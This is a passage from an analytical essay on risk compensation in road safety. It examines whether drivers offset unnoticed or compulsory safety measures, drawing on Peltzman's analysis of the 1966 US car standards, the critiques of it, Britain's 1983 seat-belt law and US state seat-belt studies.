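To avoid this, a researcher has to establish what people have noticed before looking at what they do. In the survey by Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, many owners wrongly believed that their cars lacked a feature fitted as standard. A researcher could therefore ask owners of cars with the same brakes what brakes they think they have, and compare how they drive. If the owners who knew about the brakes followed other cars more closely, that would support Evans. If both groups did so equally, the effect would not depend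 on conscious knowledge. The comparison would still be subject to selection bias, because people who read their car's manual may be more careful in other ways.

The researcher would also have to ask what people thought the measure was. Evans describes an experiment in which Denton had bars painted across a road at shrinking intervals. The pattern made drivers feel they were going faster than they were, and crash rates fell. The bars were easy to see, but they made drivers feel less safe. A visible measure therefore leads to compensation only when people see it as protection.

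### How a hidden measure comes to light

People may not notice a safety measure when it is installed but can become familiar with it later. A carmaker that pays for a safety feature has good reason to advertise it to buyers, and drivers may demonstrate it to passengers. Evans recalls that he was never at greater risk of a rear-end collision than when he rode with a driver who was showing off an experimental radar brake. One anecdote proves little, but a person who has just learned of a protection might understandably want to try it out.

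Drivers may also discover a change through the way the car handles. Evans and Rothery watched traffic at two junctions with signals. Newer cars braked harder when they stopped, and when they did not stop, they were more likely than older cars to enter the junction after the light had turned red. Kahane, whom Evans also cites, found that among cars in crashes, seven-year-old cars were about 30% less likely than new ones to have been hit from behind. Evans suspects that people drive newer cars, with their better tyres and brakes, less cautiously. Brakes wear out gradually, so drivers would be responding to a change they felt without being told about it. But people who buy new cars may be in more of a hurry, and newer cars may be hit from behind more often just because they stop more abruptly than the cars behind them.

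People may be less likely to notice a protection they have always had than one they have just gained, because they have nothing to compare it with. *Driving safety and safety engineering*, a Virginia Tech thesis, found that people drove faster after switching from no seat belt to a belt, but found no compensation when it compared separate groups of belted and unbelted drivers.

Drivers who learn in a car with a hidden safety feature may drive faster because of it, even if they never change their speed in response to it. Novices learn what speed feels comfortable in the car they have. If a hidden system prevents skids in that car, they have fewer frights while learning and may settle on a higher speed than novices in older cars would. This could matter in the long run, since most drivers will eventually have grown up with any given feature. A study comparing drivers' speeds before and after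 installation would not detect the effect, even if the whole generation drove faster than it otherwise would have.

### Late responses, and responses by other people

Even when people can see that a danger has changed, they may take a long time to adjust. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply and, according to Vrolix, accident rates returned to their previous levels over a year. If Wilde's explanation is right, drivers took that long to learn the real risk, even though they drove every day and could not overlook the change. A response to a hidden improvement would presumably take longer, if it came at all, and a study lasting one or two years could end before the response began.

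People other than the driver may also respond. A motorist sees very few serious accidents, but a road authority sees the totals for every road it manages. If deaths fall by a fifth after cars become stronger, officials may conclude that the roads are safe enough for a higher speed limit. If they weighed time against the driver's expected harm as the driver in the speed example does, they would raise the limit by 7.7%, and drivers who keep to the limit would lose 64% of the safety gain without having noticed the stronger cars. It would be hard to prove that officials had raised a limit for this reason, because they also raise limits just to shorten journeys.

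Such a decision can also affect roads it does not apply to. In 1987, the speed limit on parts of the rural Interstate system in the United States rose from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Evans cites a study of Alabama in which crashes that damaged property increased even on stretches where the limit stayed at 55. Officials can also protect a gain. Summala, who thinks speeds drift upwards as drivers get away with going faster, recommends enforced speed limits because drivers cannot safely find the right speed by trial and error.

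Vehicle designers can use up a safety margin too. Elvik (2017) observes that bigger and faster vehicles have continually eroded the margins that engineers built into roads. A curve that was generous for one decade's cars may be barely adequate for a later decade's. This can happen without any driver feeling safer, because manufacturers build cars to suit the existing roads and buyers drive them normally.

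A dangerous street can have few accidents because people avoid crossing it. The Adam Smith Institute's *Risky business* describes residential streets with fast traffic and good accident records, where parents forbid children to cross, old people are afraid to, and fit adults hurry over. Accidents are few because the residents have given up crossing freely, and an official who saw only the record might wrongly conclude that the street could take faster traffic.

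Evans's observation supports only the view that drivers seldom respond to hidden protection in the short term. Whether a society keeps the benefit for decades also depends on the people who set limits and design vehicles, and they often know about the protection.

### What compulsion changes

Risk compensation first drew attention as an objection to compulsory safety measures. A National Academies report on injury control describes critics who argued that changes in behaviour wholly or partly offset the benefits of mandates such as vehicle standards, seat-belt laws and motorcycle helmet laws. These critics expected compensation in the same cases where Choi and colleagues consider it unlikely.

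One reason to expect less compensation is that a mandate reaches people who had no plan to take more risk. In an adapted version of the speed example, two drivers each face expected crash harm of $100 a year, and a device cuts the harm at any given speed by 20%. The steady driver keeps the same speed whatever happens, so the device is worth $20 to him. For the eager driver, every extra km/h is worth as much as the last. With the device he drives 25% faster, which raises his expected harm to $125, but he values the extra speed at $50, so the device is worth $25 to him overall.

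If the device costs $22 a year, only the eager driver buys it. A study of buyers would find that harm had risen by 25%. If the law then requires the device in every car, and the two types of driver are equally common, average harm is only 2.5% higher than before anyone had the device. The average response is smaller because the steady driver now has the device too, not because compulsion has made anyone more careful.

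The two drivers value the device similarly here because it offers only modest protection. If it halved the danger, it would be worth $50 to the steady driver and $100 to the eager one, so there would be a wider range of prices at which only the eager driver would buy it. This self-selection should matter most for powerful protections that people buy to do something dangerous, such as climbing equipment. It probably matters less for an ordinary family car, which people buy for many other reasons.

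The other reason people might not respond is that the measure restricts what they can do, but this prevents compensation only in the behaviour it restricts. A rider whose scooter has a speed cap can still brake harder, and a driver who must wear a seat belt can still drive faster.

### Unwanted safety and lost choice

Peltzman, by contrast, suggests that people trade away safety they would not have paid for, which would mean they do respond to protection they did not choose. *Risky business* makes the stronger claim that people's behaviour "routinely" frustrates attempts to make them safer than they choose to be.

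The speed example supports part of this argument. A driver who never wanted the device will speed up once he has it, but by no more than a willing buyer would. The 20% cut in danger raises the best speed by 7.7% however highly the driver values time, as long as the benefit of speed takes the same form. What he paid for the device does not affect how fast he should drive now, because that money is gone either way. Peltzman's logic therefore gives a good reason to doubt that compulsion prevents compensation. Concluding that compulsion makes compensation worse requires a further assumption, for instance that people who refuse protection enjoy additional speed more than people who buy it.

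Some workplace evidence suggests that imposed safety measures can backfire. Klick and Stratmann (2003), in *Offsetting Behavior in the Workplace*, examined safety inspections and death rates in major American industries, state by state, during the 1990s. Inspectors tend to go where conditions are worst, so a simple comparison would make inspections look harmful. Klick and Stratmann therefore used instrumental variables, a technique that tries to isolate the variation in inspections that the danger itself did not cause. They still found that more inspections led to higher death rates.

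If the result is correct, f was below −1, which would be strong evidence against the idea that imposing a measure is enough to prevent offsetting. But we can't tell from death rates who changed their behaviour. Workers may have become careless around better-guarded machines, which would be risk compensation. Employers may instead have concentrated on the hazards inspectors check and neglected others, which would not be. The result also depends on whether the statistical technique removed the effect of inspectors going to dangerous places, which is difficult to verify.

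*The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, by de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, argues against compulsion on the grounds that people resent losing a freedom and may deliberately break a safety rule to assert their independence. When people feel that a precaution is their own choice, they may become more careful in other ways too, which psychologists call response generalisation. Trail (1994), in *Community-Based Feedback to Promote Road Safety*, contrasts this with risk compensation. If people start wearing seat belts more often, response generalisation predicts that their other safe driving habits will improve, while risk compensation predicts that some unsafe habit will increase.

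De la Garza and colleagues support their argument with a study of pizza-delivery drivers. Drivers at one store helped set a goal of stopping completely at junctions at least 80% of the time, while managers at another store assigned their drivers the same goal. Both groups met it, and the drivers who had helped set the goal also began using their turn signals and seat belts more.

This is evidence that choice can add to a benefit, giving an f above zero, but not that compulsion takes a benefit away. The drivers with the assigned goal stopped as often as the managers asked, and de la Garza and colleagues do not report that these drivers drove worse in other ways. The paper describes a comparison of only two stores, so differences between the managers or the neighbourhoods could also have affected the result. A goal also differs from a protective device in that its target is careful behaviour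 itself, so there is less reason to expect people to feel protected and relax.

De la Garza and colleagues' other example is weaker. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who wore masks outdoors where no rule required it also kept further away from others than people without masks did. De la Garza and colleagues think these people extended their caution because they felt they had chosen it. But people who were worried about infection had reason both to wear a mask and to keep their distance, so that worry could explain the whole pattern. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* finds that people stand closer to someone in a mask, which offsets at most part of the mask's benefit. In that study, the person who moves closer did not necessarily choose to wear a mask. Neither result isolates the effect of choice, which would require giving similar people the same mask and letting only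 some of them decide whether to wear it.

Resistance also differs from compensation in its cause. A driver who refuses to buckle up because he dislikes being told to has no extra protection to offset by driving less carefully. His refusal reduces the law's benefit, which better enforcement might restore. A driver who buckles up and then speeds in protest comes closer to the pattern that concerns Hedlund, but he is motivated by anger at the rule rather than a feeling of safety. Both drivers have to know about the measure to react this way, so people would not resist a steel beam they have never heard of.

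### How much each adjective explains

The claim that people do not compensate for involuntary, non-salient measures therefore depends mostly on people not noticing them. A person has no reason to behave differently without some information about a protection, whether from a brochure, the feel of the car or years of uneventful driving. The prediction is strongest for protection that works only in a crash, and weaker for a hidden system that affects ordinary trips.

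If people do not notice a safety measure at all, it makes little difference whether it was imposed on them. If they do notice it, imposition matters mainly when it leaves them physically unable to take the extra risk. Imposing a measure can also lower the average response by covering people who would not have bought the protection, but it does not restrain those who would have. A government that required better brakes on every car should expect drivers to use some of the improvement to go faster or follow more closely, much as they would if they had paid for the brakes themselves.

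## National death rates before and after car safety standards

The United States introduced its first national safety standards for cars in 1966. According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a chapter on economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, the standards required seat belts for every occupant, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Buyers could not refuse this equipment and would seldom notice most of it. If people do not respond to protection they neither chose nor noticed, the standards should have kept most of their benefit, but Peltzman concluded that they had not reduced road deaths.

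### How Peltzman reached his result

Nobody can observe how many Americans would have died on the roads without the standards. Peltzman estimated the number in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), in four steps:

1. He took the yearly death rate per mile driven from 1947 to 1965, before the standards.
2. He fitted a regression, an equation relating the death rate to other conditions in the same year.
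3. He put the conditions of later years, up to 1972, into the equation to predict the death rate without standards.
4. He compared the predictions with the actual death rates.

In simplified form, the equation is:

log R = a + b₁ log Y + b₂ log P + b₃ log A + b₄ log V + b₅ log K + b₆T

R is the death rate, Y is income, P is the cost of having an accident, A is alcohol consumption, V is driving speed and K is the ratio of young people to older people. T counts the years, to allow for a steady trend that the other variables don't explain. The regression estimates a and the b's from the earlier data. If b₁ were 0.5, for example, a 10% rise in income would go with a rise of about 5% in the death rate.

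Including speed in the equation probably worked against Peltzman's conclusion. If the new equipment made people drive faster, the higher speeds would raise the predicted death rate for 1972 and make the standards look more effective. The equation could therefore detect only other forms of compensation, such as following too closely or paying less attention.

For the engineering effect, Peltzman used technological studies which implied that yearly deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, so the devices should have cut deaths by about 17% (100 deaths instead of 120). He found no such cut in total deaths. His national figures over time suggested that the standards had saved some car occupants but had also led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, including crashes that damaged only property.

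Pedestrian deaths would have to rise steeply to cancel the lives saved among car occupants. If 80 of every 100 people killed are car occupants and 20 are pedestrians, a 5% fall in occupant deaths saves four people, and pedestrian deaths must rise by 20% to cancel that gain. Pedestrian deaths are therefore a useful test of whether people drove worse after the standards. The standards gave pedestrians almost no protection, so a large rise in their deaths would be hard to blame on ineffective equipment and would point to worse driving.

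But Peltzman found this shift from occupants to pedestrians only in the figures over time, not in his cross-section data, which compare different places in the same period. He was also more cautious in his longer study for the American Enterprise Institute, published the same year, where he described the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking. In his later interview with the Chicago Booth Review, he said the standards had caused more accidents but left the number of driver deaths unchanged. That differs from saving occupants at the expense of pedestrians, because it means drivers gave up all their own protection.

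Peltzman's "virtually complete" offset includes more than risk compensation. His abstract says the engineering estimates were too high because drivers responded to the devices and because buyers would have wanted some safety equipment even without a law. Suppose the devices would save 20 lives if nobody changed how they drove, and carmakers would have fitted enough of them voluntarily to save eight. The law itself could then save at most 12 lives, and changes in driving would have to cancel only those 12 for the law to have no effect.

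### What happened when others changed the model

Economists who doubted the value of regulation received Peltzman's study well. The libertarian magazine Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reported that 40 professors of law and economics had discussed it at a conference and criticised only the general limits of such statistics. Traffic researchers were more critical. Joksch and Peltzman's *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976) contains Joksch's critique and Peltzman's reply. Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. He objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors, and that some of the variables moved together. He also found that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual accident involvement.

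The regression estimated seven numbers from only 19 yearly observations, so it matters that the variables move together. Suppose income grew by 2% a year while the death rate fell by 3%. Income might have had no effect, with an underlying trend of −3% a year, or each 1% of income growth might have raised the death rate by 1%, with an underlying trend of −5%. Both explanations fit the past equally well. If income growth then slowed to 1%, the death rate would keep falling by 3% a year under the first explanation but fall by 4% a year under the second. After seven years the two predictions would differ by about 7%, a large error when the engineering effect is only 17%.

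The table shows how the estimated offset depends on the assumed trend. The estimates are based on the assumptions that the death rate fell by 19% between 1965 and 1972 and that the full engineering effect of 17% should have appeared by then.

| Assumed yearly fall without standards | Predicted rate in 1972 (1965 = 100) | Actual rate | Apparent effect of standards | Apparent offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
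| 0.4% | 97 | 81 | Deaths fall 17% | About 0% |
| 1% | 93 | 81 | Deaths fall 13% | 20% |
| 2% | 87 | 81 | Deaths fall 7% | 59% |
| 3% | 81 | 81 | No change | 100% |
| 4% | 75 | 81 | Deaths rise 8% | 145% |

The actual death rate is the same in every row. A researcher who changed the assumed trend by less than four percentage points could report anything from no compensation to harm from the standards.

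In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, the epidemiologist Leon Robertson objected mainly that Peltzman's death rates combined groups that the standards affected differently. When he accounted separately for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed proxies (measurable stand-ins for things that can't be measured) that he considered distorting, the same basic model showed that regulation had reduced deaths. He concluded that car occupants had benefited substantially and that pedestrian deaths had not changed.

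Growth in motorcycling could easily be mistaken for risk compensation. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people killed are outside cars, and that five of these are motorcyclists. If motorcycling doubles and motorcyclist deaths double with it, deaths outside cars rise from 20 to 25, or by 25%, even though car drivers are no more reckless than before. Robertson's correction fixes a specific fault in the data, so it is more convincing than just showing that a different equation gives a different answer.

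Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, also found that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model greatly altered the result. They estimated in an alternative analysis that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981. They found some compensation, but the engineering effects appeared to "swamp" it, which puts the feedback parameter f below zero but well above −1.

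The extra years help because the standards applied to new cars, which replaced old ones gradually. In 1972 many people still drove cars built before the standards, but by 1981 most of those cars had been scrapped. A longer series also includes more events unrelated to car design, such as the 1970s oil crisis and the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A researcher has to decide how much of the fall in deaths to attribute to these events. Even the limit's effect on speeds is uncertain. Semmens and Kresich (1987), in *What if Everything We Know About Highway Safety is Wrong?*, report that traffic on Arizona's rural Interstates averaged 68 miles per hour in 1973, just before the limit, and 66 in 1986.

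*A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with a richer data set. Garbacz found that the safety laws had been important in reducing deaths, and he found little or no evidence of offsetting behavior.

Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, came closer to Peltzman's position. They estimated an offset large enough to matter for total deaths, but could not measure it precisely. Their estimate depended on how people think about risk, the relative cost of repairs and the mathematical form of the equation. They predicted that two policies then under way, requiring restraint systems and relaxing speed limits, would together have only a modest effect on deaths. This prediction alone does not show a large offset, because higher speed limits would be expected to increase deaths even if nobody reacted to the restraints.

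Repair costs would matter because a seat belt protects the driver but not the car, so a belted driver still has to pay for the damage. In the earlier speed-choice example, a 20% cut in harm led to an offset of 64%. If half the expected cost of a crash is repairs, which the equipment does not reduce, the driver speeds up by only 3.6%. Injury then falls by 14%, so the offset is 29%. If an equation leaves out repair costs, the effect of a change in those costs could look like a response to safety equipment.

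The mathematical form matters because the researcher has to extend the equation beyond the years used to fit it. If a death rate fell from 100 to 60 between 1947 and 1965, it would reach 44 in 1972 if it kept falling by the same amount each year, but 49 if it kept falling by the same percentage. If the actual rate in 1972 were 44, the standards would appear to have achieved nothing under the first forecast, but to have cut deaths by about 10% under the second.

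Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) write that most tests of risk compensation had found that it offset some of the safety gains, and they count Chirinko and Harper's among them. Such findings do not show that compensation cancels the gains entirely, and the re-analyses of Peltzman's own result give little support to that stronger claim.

Peltzman also answered Robertson in 1977, and Robertson published a rejoinder the same year. In a 2016 Chicago Booth Review interview, Peltzman said that if an undergraduate handed in the seat-belt study as a term paper, he would ask the student to redo it, though he still defended the basic theory.

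Peltzman's lecture *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations* (2007) distinguishes two ways in which markets and prosperity can undermine a regulation. People may change their behaviour, or progress may produce the intended benefit anyway, though more slowly. If car buyers would eventually have demanded the same equipment, a law could have little lasting effect on deaths even if every device worked and nobody drove less carefully.

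### What a long fall in death rates can show

American deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 18 in 1925 to about 3 in 1985, according to Semmens and Kresich. This decline alone does not rule out a complete offset because, as they point out, the rate fell by close to a steady 3% a year both before and after the standards. Better roads, better medical care or more experienced drivers could have produced the decline even if drivers had offset all the benefit of the standards.

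Effective safety laws probably would not have changed the rate of decline dramatically, though Semmens and Kresich also suggest that they would have. If the engineering effect of 17% had arrived over ten years as people replaced their cars, the death rate would have fallen by just under 5% a year for that decade, instead of 3%, and then by 3% a year again. On a logarithmic chart of the whole period, where equal percentage changes have equal height, the extra decline would account for only about a tenth of the total drop. Ordinary ups and downs could easily hide it, so a smooth line is poor evidence for a complete offset too.

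Like Wilde, Semmens and Kresich find no long-term improvement in deaths per head, which were 19 per 100,000 people in both 1925 and 1985. Since deaths per mile fell sixfold, Americans were travelling about six times as far. Some of that extra travel might be a response to safer cars, as Wilde's theory implies. But people also travel more when they are richer and own more cars, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the increase safety caused.

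*Declining Death Rates Due to Safer Vehicles* (2006) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. The institute estimated how death rates would have changed between 1985 and 2004 if people had kept driving the same kinds of vehicles. It concluded that vehicles, rather than better drivers or roads, explained the decline in recent years. This is better evidence against a complete offset than the raw trend, because the study tries to separate the effect of vehicles from other causes. It could still miss compensation if drivers as a whole became less careful, because the institute would attribute the extra deaths to worse driving rather than to safer vehicles.

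NHTSA's model uses published estimates of each safety technology's effectiveness to calculate how many more people would have died from 1960 to 2012 without any of these technologies. If the estimates measure only how much a device improves survival in a given crash, they exclude any extra crashes that protected drivers cause. The total would then be closer to the number of lives the devices would save if drivers did not change their behaviour than to the number they actually saved, and could not show that risk compensation was small.

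Robertson's later work shows why estimates of how many people would have died without safety policies should be treated with caution. ISHN's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* reports his estimate that federal and state policies saved 5.8 million lives between 1968 and 2015, almost ten times a government estimate for a similar period. His figure averages about 120,000 lives a year, more than three times the 36,650 people who died on American roads in 2018. Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety considered it far too high. Evans had earlier described two well-known studies of vehicle regulation, one of them by Robertson, as "the triumph of zeal over science, or perhaps even common sense". Both studies drew on the same data, but one reported enormous benefits and the other reported none.

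A smaller decline in deaths than expected does not prove risk compensation. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter from an economics textbook, notes that deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017, and argues that they should have fallen much further because cars had become so much safer. It suggests that more aggressive driving explains the difference. But it also mentions phone use and texting as suspected reasons why the decline stalled after 2009, and drivers do not necessarily use their phones because their cars are safer.

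Estimates of the offset also depend on uncertain forecasts of the benefit. The Cato Institute's *Safety at Any Price* reports that supporters of the seat-belt standards expected them to cut the death rate of car occupants by 10 to 25% by 1972. If the actual cut had been 10%, the share of the forecast benefit that was offset would be zero under the lower forecast and 60% under the higher one. Semmens and Kresich note that only a minority of drivers used their belts, so any forecast that assumed wider use would have been too high.

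### One package of noticed and unnoticed devices

The standards covered very different devices, so even a perfect estimate of their total effect would not show whether drivers respond to protection they do not notice.

| Device | What it does | Would a driver notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belt | Holds the wearer in the seat | Yes, when wearing it |
| Padded instrument panel | Cushions a blow | It is visible but easy to forget |
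| Energy-absorbing steering column | Gives way when the driver is thrown against it | Hardly ever |
| Penetration-resistant windscreen | Helps keep the occupant's head from going through | Hardly ever |
| Dual braking system | Keeps some braking power if one part fails | Only after a failure |

Suppose the noticed devices have an engineering effect of Eₙ and the unnoticed ones an effect of Eᵤ, with separate feedback parameters fₙ and fᵤ. If their effects simply add up, then:

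realised effect = (1 + fₙ)Eₙ + (1 + fᵤ)Eᵤ

National death rates can be used to estimate, at best, the overall offset. Suppose belts and hidden devices should each cut deaths by 8%, for a total of 16%, but deaths fall by only 8%. The overall offset is then 50%. Drivers may have offset all the benefit of the belts and none of the benefit of the hidden devices, as the claim about unnoticed measures predicts, or they may have offset half the benefit of each. Because both cases produce the same total, a partial offset like the one Crandall and Graham found is not evidence against the claim.

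Peltzman's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that drivers don't respond to safety devices they don't notice. If the realised effect is zero and drivers did not respond to the hidden devices, they must have offset the belts by 200%. If few people wore belts, so that belts contributed only four of the 16 percentage points, the offset would have to be 400%. Belted drivers would then have been far more dangerous than if they had never had belts. More plausibly, the estimate of zero was wrong, or drivers responded to a general impression that new cars were safe, which they could have got from publicity about the standards even if they had never heard of a collapsible steering column.

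Adding a separate variable for each device would not help much, because a regression cannot reliably separate the effects of devices that spread at the same time. New cars brought most of the equipment onto the roads together, so the share of cars with stronger windscreens rose along with the share with better steering columns. Belts began to spread slightly earlier because some states required them before the federal government did, but that also means Peltzman's baseline up to 1965 already included some cars with belts.

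The dual braking system would have been especially informative to study on its own, because it prevents crashes and drivers do not feel it in ordinary use. Their response to it could help show whether people ignore airbags and side-guard beams because they cannot notice them or because those devices only reduce injury. National death rates cannot isolate the braking system's effect. A law that changes the use of a single device, at different times in different states, allows a much better comparison.

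## Seat-belt laws, helmet laws and mandatory equipment in motor racing

A seat-belt law imposes protection that drivers can see and feel, so researchers can use it to test whether compulsion alone stops people from compensating. As with the 1960s car standards, they usually look for extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, whom the equipment does not protect. This method misses drivers who speed only on empty roads, and changes in walking and cycling unrelated to belts can distort its results.

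The earlier speed-choice example suggests how large a rise in pedestrian harm to look for. Cohen and Einav cite laboratory evidence that a belt prevents 40 to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in crashes. In that example, a driver who gained 45% protection would go 22% faster, and the harm to an unprotected pedestrian would rise by 49%. The minister who opened the 1986 debate in Hansard's *Seat Belts* said that front-seat belt use rose from just under 40% to about 95% when Britain made belts compulsory in 1983. More than half of drivers therefore started wearing a belt almost at once, and if they had all responded like the driver in the example, harm to pedestrians would have risen by about 27%.

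### Britain's 1983 law

Parliament passed the seat-belt law for a three-year trial and asked for evidence before making it permanent. The government commissioned an independent assessment from Harvey and Durbin, two statisticians at the London School of Economics, who later published their analysis as *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (1986). They modelled monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984, allowing for traffic, petrol prices and the season. Vrolix reports that car-driver casualties fell by 23%, while pedestrian deaths rose by 7.8% and cyclist deaths by 13.4%.

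The 23% figure covers drivers killed or seriously injured, while the two increases cover deaths only. Blakemore, in *Trial Goes Full Circle*, quotes the statisticians' results for deaths and serious injuries together. On that count, pedestrian casualties fell by half a per cent and cyclist casualties rose by 5%, but neither change was statistically significant.

The police record nearly all deaths, but deaths are few, so chance affects the total more. Serious injuries are far more numerous, but one MP in the debate cited an official estimate that the police never hear about 59% of those to cyclists. Harvey and Durbin relied mainly on the serious-injury count. They left open whether risk compensation or other factors had caused the extra deaths.

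The critics' best argument compared drivers covered by the law with drivers who were not. The same MP pointed out that deaths had risen among pedestrians and cyclists hit by cars and light vans, whose drivers now mostly wore belts, but not among those hit by heavy goods vehicles. The statisticians acknowledged strong evidence that cars were killing more cyclists. John Adams, an academic at University College London and a prominent opponent of the law, had made a similar comparison using injuries. *Seat-belt legislation and risk homeostasis*, by Shannon and Szatmari, re-examined the British data. According to Vrolix, adjusting for the type of road and the victim's age left Adams's result unchanged, but adjusting for the distance each class of vehicle travelled removed part of the increase.

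Another of Adams's arguments for compensation, in *Seat belts*, is weaker because it relies on a ratio that also rises when fewer car occupants die. The ratio, pedestrian and cyclist deaths divided by car-occupant deaths, had been falling for decades but jumped from 0.81 in 1982 to 1.00 in 1983, the first year of the law. A 19% fall in car-occupant deaths would produce the whole jump without any more pedestrians or cyclists dying, and an MP who opposed the law accepted that driver deaths had fallen by 18% and front-passenger deaths by 25%.

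The most thorough re-analysis, *Trends in Drink/Driving Revealed by Recent Road Accident Data* (Broughton, 1990), came from the government's road research laboratory. Broughton identified two problems with the earlier estimates. New drink-driving rules had taken effect in May 1983, three months after the belt law, and some earlier researchers had assumed that casualties would otherwise have followed a straight-line trend. Broughton used a flexible curve instead and separated the effects of the two laws by comparing casualties between 10 pm and 4 am, when drink-driving was most common, with those during the rest of the day.

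With these changes, the increase in pedestrian casualties disappeared. Daytime pedestrian deaths were about 5% higher than expected, but deaths and serious injuries together were 3% lower, and neither difference was significant. Broughton attributed both differences to chance, because more reckless driving would be unlikely to kill more pedestrians while seriously injuring fewer. He estimated that the belt law prevented about 370 deaths in its first year, though the 90% confidence interval ran from 755 fewer deaths to 45 more. He did not analyse cyclists separately, so their extra deaths remain the best evidence of compensation in the British data.

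Deaths among rear-seat passengers also rose, by 18% over two years according to one MP. These passengers did not have to wear belts, so they would have been especially vulnerable if belted drivers had become more reckless. Harvey and Durbin doubted that explanation because serious injuries had not risen in the same way, and they called the deaths an "unexplained mystery". Some passengers may have moved to the back to avoid wearing a belt.

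Even without Broughton's corrections, the 7.8% rise in pedestrian deaths is less than a third of what the speed-choice example predicts. British drivers either valued extra speed less than the driver in the example does, or did not feel 45% safer.

### American states with strict and lenient laws

American states passed seat-belt laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. The laws also differ in strength. Under primary enforcement, police may stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Under secondary enforcement, they may fine a driver for it only after a stop for another offense.

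William Evans (an economist, not the Leonard Evans discussed earlier) and John Graham studied 50 states from 1975 to 1987. According to Vrolix, they found that belt laws reduced car-occupant deaths by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted, so they rejected risk homeostasis. But in states with secondary enforcement, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

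The rise in deaths outside cars appears mainly under the weaker secondary-enforcement laws, which is odd if belts were the cause. Cohen and Einav estimate that secondary enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and primary enforcement by about 22. If wearing belts made people drive more recklessly, primary enforcement should have produced the larger rise. The pattern suggests that something else was happening in the states with secondary enforcement, or that the estimates for small groups such as cyclists were imprecise.

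### Cohen and Einav's test

Cohen and Einav wanted to measure the effect of wearing seat belts, not just of having a law that required them. They collected yearly data on all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, during which every state except New Hampshire adopted a belt law. Their figures for belt use came mainly from observers at junctions, and they checked these against a telephone survey.

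Simply comparing belt use with deaths would be misleading, because people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. A state with rising deaths may also start a campaign to promote belts. Cohen and Einav dealt with this in two stages:

1. They estimated how much each type of law changed belt use, after removing lasting differences between states and changes that affected every state in the same year.
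2. They used only the part of belt use that the laws had produced to explain deaths, first among car occupants and then among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

State seat-belt laws can be used to estimate how belt use affects deaths if a law affects deaths only by changing belt use, and if states did not pass laws in response to deaths. Cohen and Einav argue that the timing of the laws depended on politics, such as whether a governor had devoted the legislative session to gun control or the budget. They also found no trends in deaths that predicted when a state would pass a law.

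The table shows how much the answer depends on the method. A 10% rise in belt use here is a relative increase, for example from 50% to 55% of front-seat occupants.

| What Cohen and Einav compared | Car-occupant deaths when belt use rises 10% | Deaths outside cars when belt use rises 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All states and years together | Rise 1.1% | Rise 1.6% |
| Each state with itself over time | Fall 0.5% | Fall 1.2% |
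| Only the belt use that laws produced | Fall 1.3% | Fall 0.4%, not significant |

The first row is poor evidence that belts kill pedestrians, because it also implies that belts kill the people who wear them, which is hard to believe. Cohen and Einav think that earlier researchers who reported compensation, including Garbacz in his later work on belt laws, had made this kind of comparison. When Cohen and Einav isolated the effect of the laws, they found that belts clearly protected occupants and had no detectable effect on people outside the car, including when they looked only at pedestrians. They also found no significant change in the number of accidents in the 17 states with usable records.

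"No detectable effect" does not rule out some compensation. About 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 people outside cars died each year. On the estimates in the last row, 10% more belt use would save roughly 465 occupants. The margin of error for people outside cars allows up to about 100 extra deaths, an offset of about 21%. An alternative version of the study's equation, in which deaths change linearly with belt use, allows an offset of up to about 40%. The study is therefore strong evidence against a complete offset through deaths outside cars, but weak evidence against a modest one.

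Cohen and Einav found one exception when they related deaths directly to the laws. Primary enforcement was associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars in the version of their equation that uses percentages, but the increase disappeared in the linear version. They concluded that some other factor, which they could not identify, was responsible.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and added data up to 2019, when another 21 states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. It also used a newer statistical method, because the older one can give wrong estimates when a law's effect builds up over time or differs between states. Primary laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the method. The main estimates showed no change in deaths among people outside cars.

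A few of their alternative calculations did show an increase in deaths outside cars. Primary laws were associated with an increase up to 1997 but not over the full period. Secondary laws were associated with one in a single calculation, and the switch from secondary to primary laws was in three of four calculations that gave populous states more weight. Real compensation should appear for the same kind of law under any reasonable method, so these exceptions look more like chance, although the result for the switch is consistent enough to be worth re-examining. *Risk compensation or risk reduction* (2007) found that both occupants and other road users were safer under belt laws, which is the opposite of compensation.

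Cohen and Einav's study fits the "involuntary" half of Choi and colleagues' claim unusually well, because its estimate depends on people who buckled up only when the law required it. Four states briefly repealed their laws, and belt use there dropped drastically until the laws returned. But the study doesn't show whether people who choose to wear a belt behave differently, so it cannot show that compulsion explains the lack of a response. It also weakens the case that a measure must be "non-salient" to avoid a response, since belts are salient to drivers, who fasten them on every trip.

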